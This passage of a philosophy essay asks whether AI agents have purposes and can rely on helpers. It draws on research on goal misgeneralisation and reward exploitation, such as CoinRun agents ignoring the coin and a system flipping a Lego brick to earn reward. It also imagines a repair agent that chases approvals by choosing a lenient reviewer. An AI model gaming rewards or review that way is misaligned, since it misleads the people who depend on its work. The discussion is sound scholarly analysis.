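2. that process is sensitive to instrumental value, which means that information about how outputs affect later inputs influences it, and that it functions to promote a certain kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

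A system has goals, in Butlin's sense, if and only if it is an agent. The conditions for agency exclude AlexNet, and a robot that follows a fixed program through one particular maze, because the robot's steps are useful but not learned. A system that learns which of several slot machines pays best isn't generally an agent either, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next. The Atari player is an agent, and remains one if engineers stop its training, because its choices still result from what it learned. So the repair agent isn't ruled out if the numbers in its model stay the same while it works, as they usually do.

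The blog post *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* objects that researchers who call a trained network an "agent" assume the conclusion, and it recommends the neutral word "policy". This objection to the word is fair, but Butlin also gives an argument. We can explain why the player picks up the key by pointing out that doing so led to the door, but we can't explain AlexNet's labels in this way.

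In 2022 Butlin denied that language models with only pretraining were agents. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides, he later came to count chatbots with further reinforcement learning as agents, with the reservation that their training deals with single prompts rather than whole conversations. He has fewer doubts about systems that also keep memories, reflect on them and work from a list of goals. The repair agent would have a strong claim to agency if its developer had trained it on complete repairs, since it would then search the logs because such searches had led to working programs. The developer would have chosen the reward, but as discussed earlier, the argument from derivation does not show that this would make the goal someone else's.

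This is a modest notion of a goal, and Butlin says he doesn't mean it to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. Even so, it gives a better reason to attribute ends to some AI systems than the fact that engineers built them to be useful.

### Too many candidates

Suppose that every program that passed its tests in training also worked. Training then favoured making programs work, but it equally favoured passing tests, earning a high score and writing the sort of code that tends to pass. Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem about frogs, which snap at small dark things that move. In the ponds where frogs evolved, most of those things were flies, so the question is whether selection favoured catching flies, catching food or catching small dark things.

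A system trained with reward doesn't necessarily have reward as its goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) names as one of the field's dogmas the hypothesis that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising a reward signal. Even if that is a useful way to specify a task, the trained system may pursue something else. For example, the bird may peck to get pellets, even though a pleasant taste strengthened its pecking.

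The designers' intention is another possible source of a system's purpose, though it can conflict with what they rewarded. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* describes a 2017 attempt to teach a system to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones. The researchers rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to turn the red brick over, which raised the underside without any stacking. A theory that derives purposes from what training favoured implies that the system learned to do what it was for, even though the researchers wanted it to stack the bricks.

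Dretske's third condition may help choose among the remaining candidates, because it concerns which correlation explains why the connection formed. If a state inside the repair agent had tracked passed tests, and would have formed the same connections even if the programs had been broken, that is some reason to say the agent learned to pass tests. But when two features always occur together in training, a state that tracks one also tracks the other, and the training history may not show which one the system learned to produce. One can then ask what the system does when one feature occurs without the other.

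### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left, jumps over obstacles, avoids monsters and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

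Heading for "the end" could mean heading for the final wall or just moving right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to test which the agent was doing. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time. But the critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward to guide the training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Two parts of the system had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, which makes it harder to say that training gave the system one particular purpose.

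In another game, agents collected keys to open chests and earned points only for opening chests. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. They had apparently come to treat collecting keys as an end, rather than only as a means of opening chests.

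There is evidence that agents like these pursue a goal rather than simply fail. In a simpler grid world, Langosco and colleagues calculated whether a system's path fitted the pursuit of some goal better than it fitted an arbitrary rule for moving. They put the probability that the system was goal-directed at 0.9999 for one that went to where its goal used to be, and at about 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

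More varied training makes the problem less common. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of the level, and the agent learned to find them anywhere. But developers can't vary everything, and they may not know which differences will matter.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why rare exceptions may not be enough. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise average reward. If the coin is out of place in one level in a thousand, an agent that always runs to the end does almost as well on average as one that fetches the coin. The alternative is to minimise regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score, in whichever situation makes that gap largest. By this measure,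 an agent that always runs to the end does badly, however rare the unusual level is. An idealised version of this training is guaranteed in theory to prevent the problem, but in experiments current versions only made it less common.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effects of training in more than one stage, which is usual for language models. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Most agents then had a second stage of training, usually with a different object. Brown and Young tested each of 108 agents in mazes with two objects, with 100 runs for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

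These agents were never trained to choose between two objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, a single ranking inferred from some of the pairs correctly predicted which object it would favour in about 90 per cent of the others. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second, even for features that the second object lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could significantly change an agent's final preferences. So an agent's most recent reward may be a poor guide to its goals.

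It is also hard to predict which substitute a system will learn. Brown and Young's agents usually relied more on shape than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time.

These agents were all small networks in simple games, and none received instructions in words. They show that an agent can learn a goal other than the one it was rewarded for, but not how often this happens in a language model whose prompt states what the user wants.

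### A network with no history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp. The lightning destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby, and by coincidence turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, called Swampman, goes to Davidson's house and seems to recognise his friends. Davidson held that it can't recognise them, because it has never met them.

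Suppose a faulty program fills a file with random numbers that happen to match every number in the repair agent's model. This will never happen, but it tests the theory. The company installs the file by mistake, and that afternoon the new agent finds the fault, hands over the review and schedules a release for six. If having a goal requires a history of learning, this agent has no goals, at least at first. Similarly, Butlin thinks Swampman would not immediately be an agent. An ordinary copy of the model is different because its numbers come from the original's training.

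The verdict is easier to accept about functions than about the agent. If lightning assembled a heart, we could say that it had no function yet and still transplant it. But if the reviewer crashes, the random network will look for another one, just as the trained network would. A defender can reply that only the trained network does this because similar steps once led to success. That history explains how the network came to be disposed to look for another reviewer. But the crash, the deadline and the plan explain why it does so on this occasion, and they are the same for both networks.

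The random network might also acquire a history quickly. According to the lecture slides, Butlin regards a chatbot without further training as a borderline case, depending on whether it learns systematically enough from the text it is given. If the random network stops trying one kind of repair because the first attempt failed, perhaps it has already begun to learn in the right way.

A more realistic case is a network trained to imitate another. Butlin considers a system that learns, by the same method as AlexNet, to make the choices a reinforcement learner would make. He denies that it is an agent, even if the two behave identically, because its training did not depend on what those choices led to. Developers do train cheap models on the outputs of expensive ones. If the company replaced the repair agent with a perfect imitation overnight, Butlin's view would imply that nothing was pursuing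 the goal the next day, even though the same work was being done in the same way.

That implication seems too hard to accept. An agent's history is good evidence about its purposes and often explains how it got them, but having a purpose probably depends on how the agent now works. On this view, any argument that Block's table lacks purposes has to rest on how the table works internally, rather than on where its answers came from.

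### When the trained purpose and the given purpose differ

Training can't have selected the repair agent for mending this particular program, because the developer had never heard of the program. Millikan's discussion of chameleons suggests that the agent may still have this purpose. A chameleon's skin has the function of matching whatever the animal is sitting on. If someone puts the chameleon on a surface of a new shade, its skin has the function of matching that shade, even though no ancestor's skin ever did so. Similarly, if training favoured carrying out whatever task the instructions described, the manager's message supplies the details of a purpose that the agent already had in general form. According to the lecture slides, a related open question in Butlin's later work is whether training has given language models the function of responding to a stated goal with outputs that serve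 it.

Suppose instead that the agent learned only to get approvals and pass tests. The manager asks for a program that pays each invoice once and that no thief can exploit. The agent has time to use a thorough reviewer but picks a lenient one who approves almost everything. Did the agent rely on the wrong reviewer?

In *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Chen (2021) treats trust as a relation between the one who trusts, the one trusted, an action, and a goal that makes the action desirable. Reliance has a similar structure, so whether an AI system can have pragmatic reasons for relying on others depends on which goal we have in mind.

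Alonso's conditions refer to an end that the relying agent has. If this agent's end is to get approvals, its reliance on the lenient reviewer may be sensible, and its fault is that it did a different job from the one it was given. The manager has good reason to complain about that, but not to say that the agent chose its helper foolishly.

Reliance should be judged by the end that guides an agent now, which may differ from what selection or training favoured. Natural selection gave people sexual desires because those desires led to offspring, but a couple who don't want children are not relying badly on a contraceptive just because it prevents conception. The repair agent's current end could be the manager's purpose, the purpose its training rewarded or, as with the CoinRun agent, a substitute that nobody intended.

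An experiment by Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, shows how a verdict about asking for help depends on the standard used. They gave a CoinRun agent access to an expert, a second agent trained on levels where the coin could be anywhere. Whenever the first agent was unusually uncertain about its next move, the expert chose the move instead. Over a thousand levels, the agent reached more coins with this help than alone. But it mostly asked at the far right wall, after passing the coin, and rarely when it came to the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better.

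The agent asked for help at the wrong time if its goal was to fetch coins. If its goal was to reach the end of the level, it asked when it had arrived and the level unexpectedly failed to finish, but the expert's skill at finding coins was no use for that. Trinh and colleagues, not the agent, set the rule for when it asked, so this is at best a simple model of reliance. Their further tests suggested that the agent's internal state didn't represent the coin at all. If so, it is hard to see how the agent could have been relying on the expert to get the coin, even if its designers wanted it to fetch coins.

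Some agents may have no single purpose by which to judge their choices. Shea (2025) argues in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* that goal-directed processing isn't enough for agency unless the system's purposes have some unity. If the repair agent wavered between aiming for a secure program and aiming for quick approval, the manager could still judge the afternoon's work by her own purpose, but she might be unable to say whether the agent had chosen the right reviewer for its purpose.

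## Whether a purpose must matter to the one who has it

The agent's thread ends whether the repair works and the manager closes the job, or it fails and she gives up on it. If it fails, the company may lose money and the manager may have an awkward conversation with the finance director, but it is hard to name anything the agent itself would gain or lose. For many people, this is the real objection to saying that it has a purpose. They think that even if an agent steers towards a result, has the right history of training and behaves just as if it wanted the result, it has no purpose of its own unless success or failure makes a difference to it.

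Philosophers have developed this objection in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some hold that things can matter only to something that has to keep itself in existence, and others that they can matter only to something that feels. Something can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. A bacterium has to keep itself in existence but probably feels nothing, while the goddess Athena in the *Odyssey* has strong feelings but doesn't have to keep herself in existence, because she can't die.

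### Having to keep oneself going

Jonas, who accused cyberneticists of confusing serving a purpose with having one, based his own account of purpose on metabolism. Unlike a stone, which continues to exist without doing anything, an animal has to keep replacing the material it is made of, by digesting food, building it into its body and getting rid of the waste, or it dies. Jonas concluded that an organism is concerned with its own existence in a way that no machine is. Food is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever anyone else thinks. A torpedo can lie safely in its crate for years, and it destroys itself when it hits its target.

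In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described this kind of self-maintenance more exactly. They called a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if its parts form a network of processes that makes those same parts and separates the network from its surroundings. A cell's enzymes drive reactions that build more enzymes and a membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to react. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than its own parts. Maturana and Varela at first denied that autopoiesis involved any purpose, but Varela and Andreas Weber later argued that it gives organisms an intrinsic purpose.

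Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, pointed out that autopoiesis is all or nothing. A cell with an hour's food left is producing itself just as much as a cell with a week's food, so autopoiesis alone can't explain why the first cell is worse off. Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, a system's capacity to respond to whether it is heading towards the limits of what it can survive, and to change course before reaching them. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe later developments of this kind as extensions of the original theory, and perhaps departures from it.

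In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) use self-maintenance to explain what the parts of an organism are for. A heart's pumping helps keep the animal alive, and the living animal supplies and repairs the heart. So the pumping helps explain why the heart still exists, but the thumping noise it makes does not. They call such a loop "closure". A part has a function if its effects belong to such a loop, in a self-maintaining system whose different parts make different contributions. This excludes a candle flame, which keeps itself going by melting the wax it burns but has no distinct parts that contribute in different ways.

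On this account, a part's function depends on how the system works now, not on a history of selection. If lightning assembled a whole animal, its heart would have a function from the first beat. The account also offers an answer to Searle, who held that saying the heart's function is to pump adds a judgment that survival is worth promoting. On the organisational account, observers don't supply the standard, because the animal would not exist unless its parts generally met it. But Searle could agree that pumping keeps the animal in existence and still ask why that should count as success. Barrett similarly questions whether Weber and Varela's argument restores genuine purpose to biology or only gives a more sophisticated explanation of why organisms seem to have purposes.

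### A bacterium and a language model

The usual example in this literature is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. *E. coli* swims fairly straight for about a second, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. Receptors on its surface let it compare the amount of sugar around it with the amount a few seconds earlier. When the level is rising, it tumbles less often, so it swims further towards the sugar than away from it and gradually gets closer. It then absorbs the sugar and uses it to power its swimming and to build more membrane and more receptors.

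Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply three conditions for agency that Barandiaran had earlier proposed with other colleagues:

1. **Individuality:** the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
2. **Normativity:** what it needs in order to continue determines what is good or bad for it.
3. **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the source of its own behaviour, and regulates its dealings with its surroundings according to those norms.

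The bacterium meets all three conditions. It makes its own membrane, sugar is good for it because of how it sustains itself, and it swims to the sugar instead of drifting there on a current. Barandiaran and Almendros don't think agency has to be metabolic. A person is also a network of habits that lasts because she keeps exercising them, and her norms can come from the identity those habits make up. Their example is someone who thinks of himself as a philosopher and therefore struggles to get his sentences right.

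Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third. People keep it running, and it is hard even to say what would be sustaining itself, since the hardware is unaffected by what it processes. Nothing threatens the model if it performs badly, and its training reduced error measured against a standard set from outside. It also does nothing until it receives a prompt. They grant that a model extended into an agent can partly overcome this passivity, because its earlier output shapes what it does next. They call its work "purpose-structured", because the model learned from texts that express human purposes, but deny that it is purposeful.

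The third condition supports the sceptic's case least. The repair agent did nothing until the manager wrote to it, but many employees also start a job only when asked. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a language model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it. That is a poor description of an agent that runs a test, finds that its repair has failed and writes another. They could count the test result as a prompt, but by that standard a clerk who learns of her mistake from a returned parcel also needs prompting.

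They are right about the first two conditions, since the repair agent doesn't make its own chips and a failed repair doesn't endanger it. But the bacterium is less helpful than it looks in explaining why a purpose should require these conditions. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it can hardly use as food. Its receptors respond to a molecule's shape, whether or not the molecule nourishes it. So the bacterium steers by what its receptors detect, much as the torpedo steers by its sensors. The difference is that what the bacterium reaches usually keeps it alive.

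This explains why sugar is good for the bacterium, but something can be good for a thing without being an end that the thing acts for. Rain, for example, is good for a tree. Self-maintenance seems to explain how a thing can have interests, but we need a further argument to show that only things with such interests can have ends.

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, make an argument of this more ambitious kind. They hold that an algorithm can work only on a problem that somebody has already defined. An organism could respond to indefinitely many things around it, and it must work out which are relevant before it can solve any problem. They argue that no set of formal rules can fully capture how organisms do this. In their view, it depends on how living things produce themselves, so agency isn't computational, even in bacteria.

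The repair agent seems to do at least some of what Jaeger and colleagues have in mind. The manager didn't say which of the company's files mattered, so the agent had to find the few lines responsible for the double payments. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that it learned what is relevant from texts by living people, but the manager's employees also learned much of what is relevant to accounting from other people. Even if they are right that no algorithm does everything an organism does in finding what is relevant, an algorithm might still do enough of it to pursue an end.

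### Ends that don't serve survival

Suppose a man goes on hunger strike to get a prisoner released. He is too weak to go out, so he relies on a friend to take his letter to a newspaper. Getting the prisoner released is clearly his own purpose, and pursuing it may kill him.

Barandiaran and Almendros can answer that a person's goals ultimately rest on preserving an identity, and that the hunger striker is preserving himself as a man of principle. This is plausible for him but harder to apply to Alonso's smoker, who wants to quit a habit he has had for years. One could say that the smoker is protecting a different part of his identity, such as being a responsible father. But if every end protects some identity, the requirement no longer excludes much, since the repair agent might be preserving its identity as a careful programmer.

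Another answer is that only a self-maintaining thing can have ends, even though its ends needn't help to maintain it. The hunger striker is no counterexample, because he is alive. But this removes the reason for requiring self-maintenance, which was that success and failure were supposed to matter to an organism because its existence depended on them. If the hunger striker's purpose is his own even though success may kill him, something else makes it his own, and it's unclear why a thing whose existence was never in danger couldn't have that too.

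Athena's existence is never at stake. She wants Odysseus to get home, and Hermes carries the order that makes Calypso let him go. If purposes require a struggle to stay in existence, Athena has no purposes and can't be relying on Hermes, but readers follow this part of the story easily. A defender of Jonas might say that readers understand her only because Homer gave her a human temper. That may be true, but her temper has to do with what she feels rather than how she stays alive.

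### Machines with something to lose

Even if purposes require self-maintenance, this might exclude only the machines people have built so far. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, object that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They propose machines that must keep their own internal states within safe limits, as animals do, and suggest that such machines might come to care about what they do.

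Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, built a simple version. A small neural network had to recognise handwritten digits, and the digits could change its learning rate, which determines how much it adjusts itself after an error. The digits 0 to 4 lowered the rate and the digits 5 to 9 raised it. At intervals of, for example, 100 digits, the network could accept or refuse the effect of the latest one:

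1. The network labelled the digit, which gave a prediction of whether accepting it would raise or lower the learning rate.
2. The program simulated the network training on its most recent digits, once at the changed rate and once at the current one.
3. If the changed rate led to better recognition of those digits, the network accepted the change.

Man and colleagues then made the environment unstable by repeatedly swapping the labels of two digits, so that, for example, every picture of a nine now counted as a zero. With few or no swaps, a network with a constant learning rate did slightly better than the self-regulating one. With a swap every 100 digits, the constant-rate network did little better than guessing, while the self-regulating network kept improving. The self-regulating network raised its learning rate quickly when swaps became frequent but was slow to lower it when they became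 rare again. Man and colleagues note that they used only two fairly simple sets of images and didn't compare their method with the standard ways of adjusting learning rates.

The paper describes the network as vulnerable to its own mistakes, but this vulnerability is quite limited. In the pseudocode, a digit's effect depends on the label the network gives it, even if that label is wrong. A network that mistakes a 3 for an 8 is offered the increase it predicted, whereas an animal that mistakes a poisonous berry for a safe one still gets poisoned. The network also accepts a change only after testing it in a simulation with favourable results, and the worst outcome is that it recognises fewer digits. The experiment gives some evidence that self-regulation helps a system learn in changing conditions, but not that anything matters to the system.

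*Neural Autopoiesis* (2020) reports a result closer to Varela's idea, from experiments with living neurons and artificial networks. When a network's actions could stop a stimulus, it learned those actions. When they couldn't, the connections from the stimulated neurons weakened, so the stimulus had less influence on the rest of the network. The researchers interpret the neurons that the network could control as its self and the others as outside it. This interpretation is interesting partly because the network's own activity produced the boundary, but quite simple feedback devices can also avoid a stimulus.

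Engineers could go further by making the repair agent pay for its own computing with a fee it earned for each successful job, and the company could delete it when its money ran out. Fixing the program would then affect whether the agent continued to exist.

But this would give the agent another goal, staying solvent, and might reduce the repair to a means of paying its bills. A clerk who stops duplicate payments only to keep her wages doesn't have that purpose more fully than a colleague who would stop them even if his wages didn't depend on it. The fee might also make the agent worse at the repair by giving it a reason to prefer a lenient reviewer, who would get it paid sooner. So a threat to the agent's existence could explain why it wanted to stay solvent, but that threat isn't what would make stopping the double payments its own purpose.

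### Caring and feeling

In 1979 the philosopher John Haugeland argued that computers couldn't understand ordinary language because they "don't give a damn". To follow a story, he thought, a reader has to appreciate what the people in it stand to lose, and only someone whose own life can go well or badly can do that. Language models now summarise stories and, as Barandiaran and Almendros point out, explain jokes. Unless these models already care, it seems that a system can do much of what Haugeland had in mind without caring. But his claim that computers don't care doesn't depend on what they can do with stories, since a model may explain what Macbeth stands to lose and still have nothing to lose itself.

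Galen Strawson and Declan Smithies have defended theories on which desire requires feeling. Chalmers explains in *Sentience and Moral Status* that, on such theories, a creature desires something only if it would feel pleasure or satisfaction at getting it, or perhaps at the prospect. If these theories are right and having a purpose involves desire, then AI systems that feel nothing have no purposes.

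Smithies supports this with an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn. Radioman is disposed to turn on radios. He doesn't want to hear the news or the music, and he gets no pleasure from turning them on. Smithies concludes that Radioman has no good reason to turn radios on and doesn't really desire to.

This is an awkward case for anyone who identifies purposes by behaviour. Radioman might walk round a table to reach a radio, buy batteries for it and ask a neighbour to turn on the one next door. The same signs of persistence and planning seemed to show that the repair agent had a purpose, so perhaps the agent relates to invoices as Radioman does to radios. Chalmers thinks Radioman does want to turn on radios, and that this gives him at least some reason to do it, if not a very good one.

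Radioman neither enjoys having radios on nor thinks it is good for them to be on. Enjoying something and thinking it good usually go together, but Chalmers separates them with philosophical Vulcans, a more extreme version of the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*. A philosophical Vulcan is conscious and can see, think and act, but never feels pleasure, pain, happiness or distress. She may still judge that advancing science is important, and so spend her life on research. Chalmers argues that her judgment then plays the normal role of a desire. A feeling theorist has to say that she never wanted to advance science, which is hard to believe of someone who worked on it for thirty years.

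Chalmers also appeals to evidence that the brain has separate systems for wanting and liking, a distinction drawn by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge. Rats that have lost nearly all of the brain chemical dopamine still show signs of enjoying sugar when it touches their tongues, but they won't go and get it. Conversely, people with addictions can crave drugs they no longer enjoy. The evidence is relevant but doesn't fully establish that Vulcans are possible, because people with addictions have felt pleasure at other times and a Vulcan never has. Chalmers himself quotes a lecture in which Kant suggests that rational beings without pleasure or displeasure would understand everything without being moved by any of it.

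We can only imagine Vulcans, and we may really be imagining reserved people who feel faint satisfactions. Still, ordinary life gives Chalmers some support. People renew their car insurance because they judge that they should, and most of them feel little about it before or afterwards. If that judgment is enough to explain why they do it, it is hard to see why they would also need to be capable of pleasure.

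Vulcans are conscious, so they don't show that something without experience can have an aim. Chalmers allows, for the sake of argument, that even a philosophical zombie, which behaves like a person but has no experience, could have desires that don't involve feeling. He is inclined to deny that zombies matter morally. So he treats whether something has desires as a separate question from whether it matters morally for its own sake.

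Discussions of feeling in AI often concern the moral question, which largely depends on whether things can go well or badly for the system. *Speciesism & Sentientism* argues that no non-conscious entity clearly has interests, while Delon's *Agential value* argues that things can be good or bad for beings that don't feel. Neither view settles whether an AI system has ends, because a being's interests and its ends can conflict, as the hunger striker's do.

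The neuroscientist Anil Seth has recently made a case that would unite the two versions of the objection. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he challenges the assumption that the right computation would be enough for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks AI is unlikely to become conscious on its current path, but that conscious AI would be more plausible if AI systems became more like brains or living things. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner finds Seth's position indispensable to a balanced science of AI consciousness, but objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems.

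If consciousness requires life, as Seth argues, and purposes require consciousness, then the repair agent has no purposes, because it isn't alive. But Seth's argument supports only the first claim. The ferry company is a reason to doubt the second, since it orders a new boat for the sake of the island and presumably feels nothing. A defender of the second claim can point out that the people who work for the company have feelings. But a director who votes for the new boat may feel only bored by the meeting, and her boredom isn't what makes connecting the island one of the company's purposes.

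### Whether reliance needs anything to be at stake

The requirement that something matter to the agent fits trust better than it fits reliance. Trust can be betrayed, and it is hard to see how anyone could betray a thing that nothing could hurt or disappoint. But an agent can rely on something, such as a rope, without being open to betrayal.

Someone can rely on another person without caring about the outcome, although Alonso's hopeful dancer has the dance as an end because he cares about it. Suppose that on a temp's last afternoon in an office, when the company has already paid her, her manager asks her to get a parcel to a client. She doesn't care whether it arrives. She books a courier, tells the client to expect the parcel by noon the next day, and goes home. She has relied on the courier. If he loses the parcel, her plan has failed, even though she is no worse off and will never find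 out.

Even if she doesn't care about doing her job properly, and books the courier only because that was the next thing on her list, she still seems to rely on him. A critic could reply that she can take on a job she doesn't care about only because she is the sort of being that cares about other things. This reply has the same gap as the claim that only self-maintaining things can have ends, even ends that don't help to maintain them. If her capacity to care plays no part in her dealings with the courier, it is unclear why it should determine whether she relies on him.

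People also rely on others for results that can't affect them. A woman who writes a will relies on her executor to give her piano to a school. By the time he acts, she is dead and can't feel disappointed. She may get some satisfaction while alive from expecting him to do it, but she would get just as much if he were secretly planning to sell the piano. If he did sell it, her reliance would have failed to serve her end, which was for the school to have the piano.

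On this evidence, reliance requires an end that the plan can fail to achieve, but it doesn't require that the relying party lose anything if the plan fails. Suppose the repair agent has the end of getting suppliers paid once, and at six it releases a program that still pays them twice. Its plan has failed by that standard, even though the agent suffers no loss or regret when its thread closes. This doesn't show that the agent has that end, but anyone who denies that it relies on the reviewer needs a better reason than that the agent has nothing to lose.

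Having something to lose may still affect how well people choose whom to rely on. The temp might book the first courier on the list, while someone whose job depended on the parcel would probably ask how many parcels the courier had lost that year. But fear of losing a job isn't the only thing that could lead someone to ask. A temp with a settled habit of checking couriers would ask too, even on her last afternoon, and would choose just as well.

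## How an AI agent can evaluate another agent's help

An agent that evaluates help needs to represent what it is trying to achieve, whether the helper can and will do its part, and how that would contribute to the result. For example, a temp who asks how many parcels a courier lost last year, rather than what colour his vans are, already has some idea of which facts about a courier matter for her purpose.

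The last of these is easy to overlook. An excellent report is useless if it is about an outdated version of the code. But a reviewer can be fairly bad and still contribute enough. For example, if only one repair in ten contains a serious flaw, a reviewer that misses half of those flaws still leaves 95 releases in 100 safe. So to work out what the help is worth, the repair agent needs some idea of how often its own repairs go wrong, as well as the reviewer's record.

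### The beliefs behind a decision to delegate

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, two researchers at Italy's National Research Council, tried to list everything such an evaluation contains. They call the evaluation "trust", as do most of the engineers who have built on their work, although it need not involve the good will that Baier had in mind. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, describe trust as the mental counterpart of delegation, in which one agent makes another's action part of its own plan. In their model, an agent that trusts a helper has a goal and the following beliefs:

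1. **Competence:** the helper can produce the result the agent needs.
2. **Disposition:** the helper will actually do it.
3. **Dependence:** the agent needs the helper, or is at least better off relying on it than not.
4. **Fulfilment:** the goal will be achieved, thanks to the helper.
5. **Willingness:** the helper has decided to do the task and intends to do it.
6. **Persistence:** the helper is unlikely to change its mind.
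7. **Self-confidence:** the helper knows that it can do the task.

The last three apply only to helpers with minds, and they mostly explain why the agent expects the helper to act. But a helper doesn't need a mind. According to *From Manifesta to Krypta*, an agent needs a theory of mind to trust a cognitive agent, but to trust a simple tool it only needs a theory of how the tool works. So the repair agent could evaluate the reviewer without deciding whether the reviewer has intentions, as long as it can predict whether a report will arrive.

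The party that trusts has to meet a higher standard. Castelfranchi and Falcone claim that only an agent with goals and beliefs can trust another agent. It needs beliefs because they define trust as consisting of beliefs. They argue that it needs goals because an agent trusts someone only in relation to something it wants to achieve, and without goals it couldn't really decide or care about anything. This supports the purpose condition, but it treats deciding and caring as though they went together. The temp chose a courier without caring about the parcel, so an agent seems able to decide if it has a goal, even if it doesn't care.

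Castelfranchi and Falcone also say that the goals must be internal and explicit. The repair agent's goal is explicit in a plain sense, because the manager's instruction is part of the text it works from, and an interpretationist will attribute beliefs to it as readily as goals. But a dog that wants to go out may scratch at the chair of the one person in the family who usually opens the door. The dog has probably never represented its goal explicitly, and it surely has no view about whether that person is self-confident. It still seems to rely on them, and to have picked them because they tend to help. So the seven beliefs are more plausible as a description of a thorough evaluation than as a minimum for relying on someone. Castelfranchi and Falcone come close to accepting this in a footnote, where they allow that rational trust can rest on simple learning from repeated experience, without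 understanding why the helper succeeds.

### Why not just use a probability?

The economist Oliver Williamson argued that talk of trust adds nothing to the analysis of commerce, because people in business simply calculate risks. Castelfranchi and Falcone agree that the word would be redundant if trust were only a probability, but they reply with the example of an anxious father whose daughter is going out with a boy from her brother's school. The father asks his son about the boy's character and upbringing, not for the probability that the boy will hurt her, and he isn't interested in the boy's artistic talent or the colour of his car. We can't explain from the probability alone why some of these facts should change it and others shouldn't.

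They also point out that the right response to a low number depends on its cause. Suppose the repair agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of getting a sound report by six. If the reviewer has a long queue, the agent could send the code earlier or ask for priority. If the reviewer is careless, neither would help, and the agent should look for another reviewer. An agent with only the number wouldn't know which to do.

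Castelfranchi and Falcone suggest that two agents might decide differently even when success is equally likely, because one is more worried about bad helpers than about bad luck. That may well be true of people, but it is less clear that acting on this worry would be sensible if the probabilities really are equal and the agent cannot change them.

They do use numbers, but they calculate them from the beliefs. In their formula,

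degree of trust = opportunity × ability × intention × persistence

where each factor measures how strongly the agent holds the corresponding belief about the helper. Opportunity covers outside circumstances, such as whether the reviewer's server will be running. If the repair agent is 95 per cent confident about each factor, its degree of trust is about 0.81. If it is 90 per cent confident about each, the result is only 0.66, so several reassuring judgements can combine into a rather doubtful plan.

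The formula assumes that the factors are independent, but they often won't be. An overworked reviewer may be both short of time and likely to abandon the job, so multiplying the two figures would count the same problem twice. The formula also leaves out how much the goal matters and whether the agent could achieve it alone. Castelfranchi and Falcone include these at a later step, when the agent decides what to do.

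Some evidence suggests that agents choose helpers better when they consider more than past performance. In *Contract Nets for Evaluating Agent Trustworthiness* (2005), Falcone, Pezzulo and colleagues compared three kinds of simulated agent that had to delegate tasks. One picked helpers at random, another used only their past performance, and the third modelled their abilities, their motivation and the effects of the environment. The third kind did best. We would expect this when those features affect performance and the agent can find out about them. An agent that had to guess at a helper's motivation might do better to rely on the helper's past performance.

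### What other models take for granted

In 2010 the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo proposed a simpler account of trust between artificial agents, or "e-trust", defining it in a way that doesn't require mental states or feelings. One agent has a goal, and another can perform an action that would achieve it. The first agent calculates how often the second has succeeded at similar tasks. If that figure reaches a threshold, the first agent counts the second as trustworthy and can leave the action to it.

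The evaluation mainly uses a record of past performance and produces a score that determines whether the agent may delegate. This is easy to build, but a success rate doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A reviewer that has succeeded three times out of three has a better rate than one that has succeeded 290 times out of 300, though most people would rather use the second. A standard correction, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record. The estimates are then 0.8 (4/5) for the first reviewer and about 0.96 (291/302) for the second.

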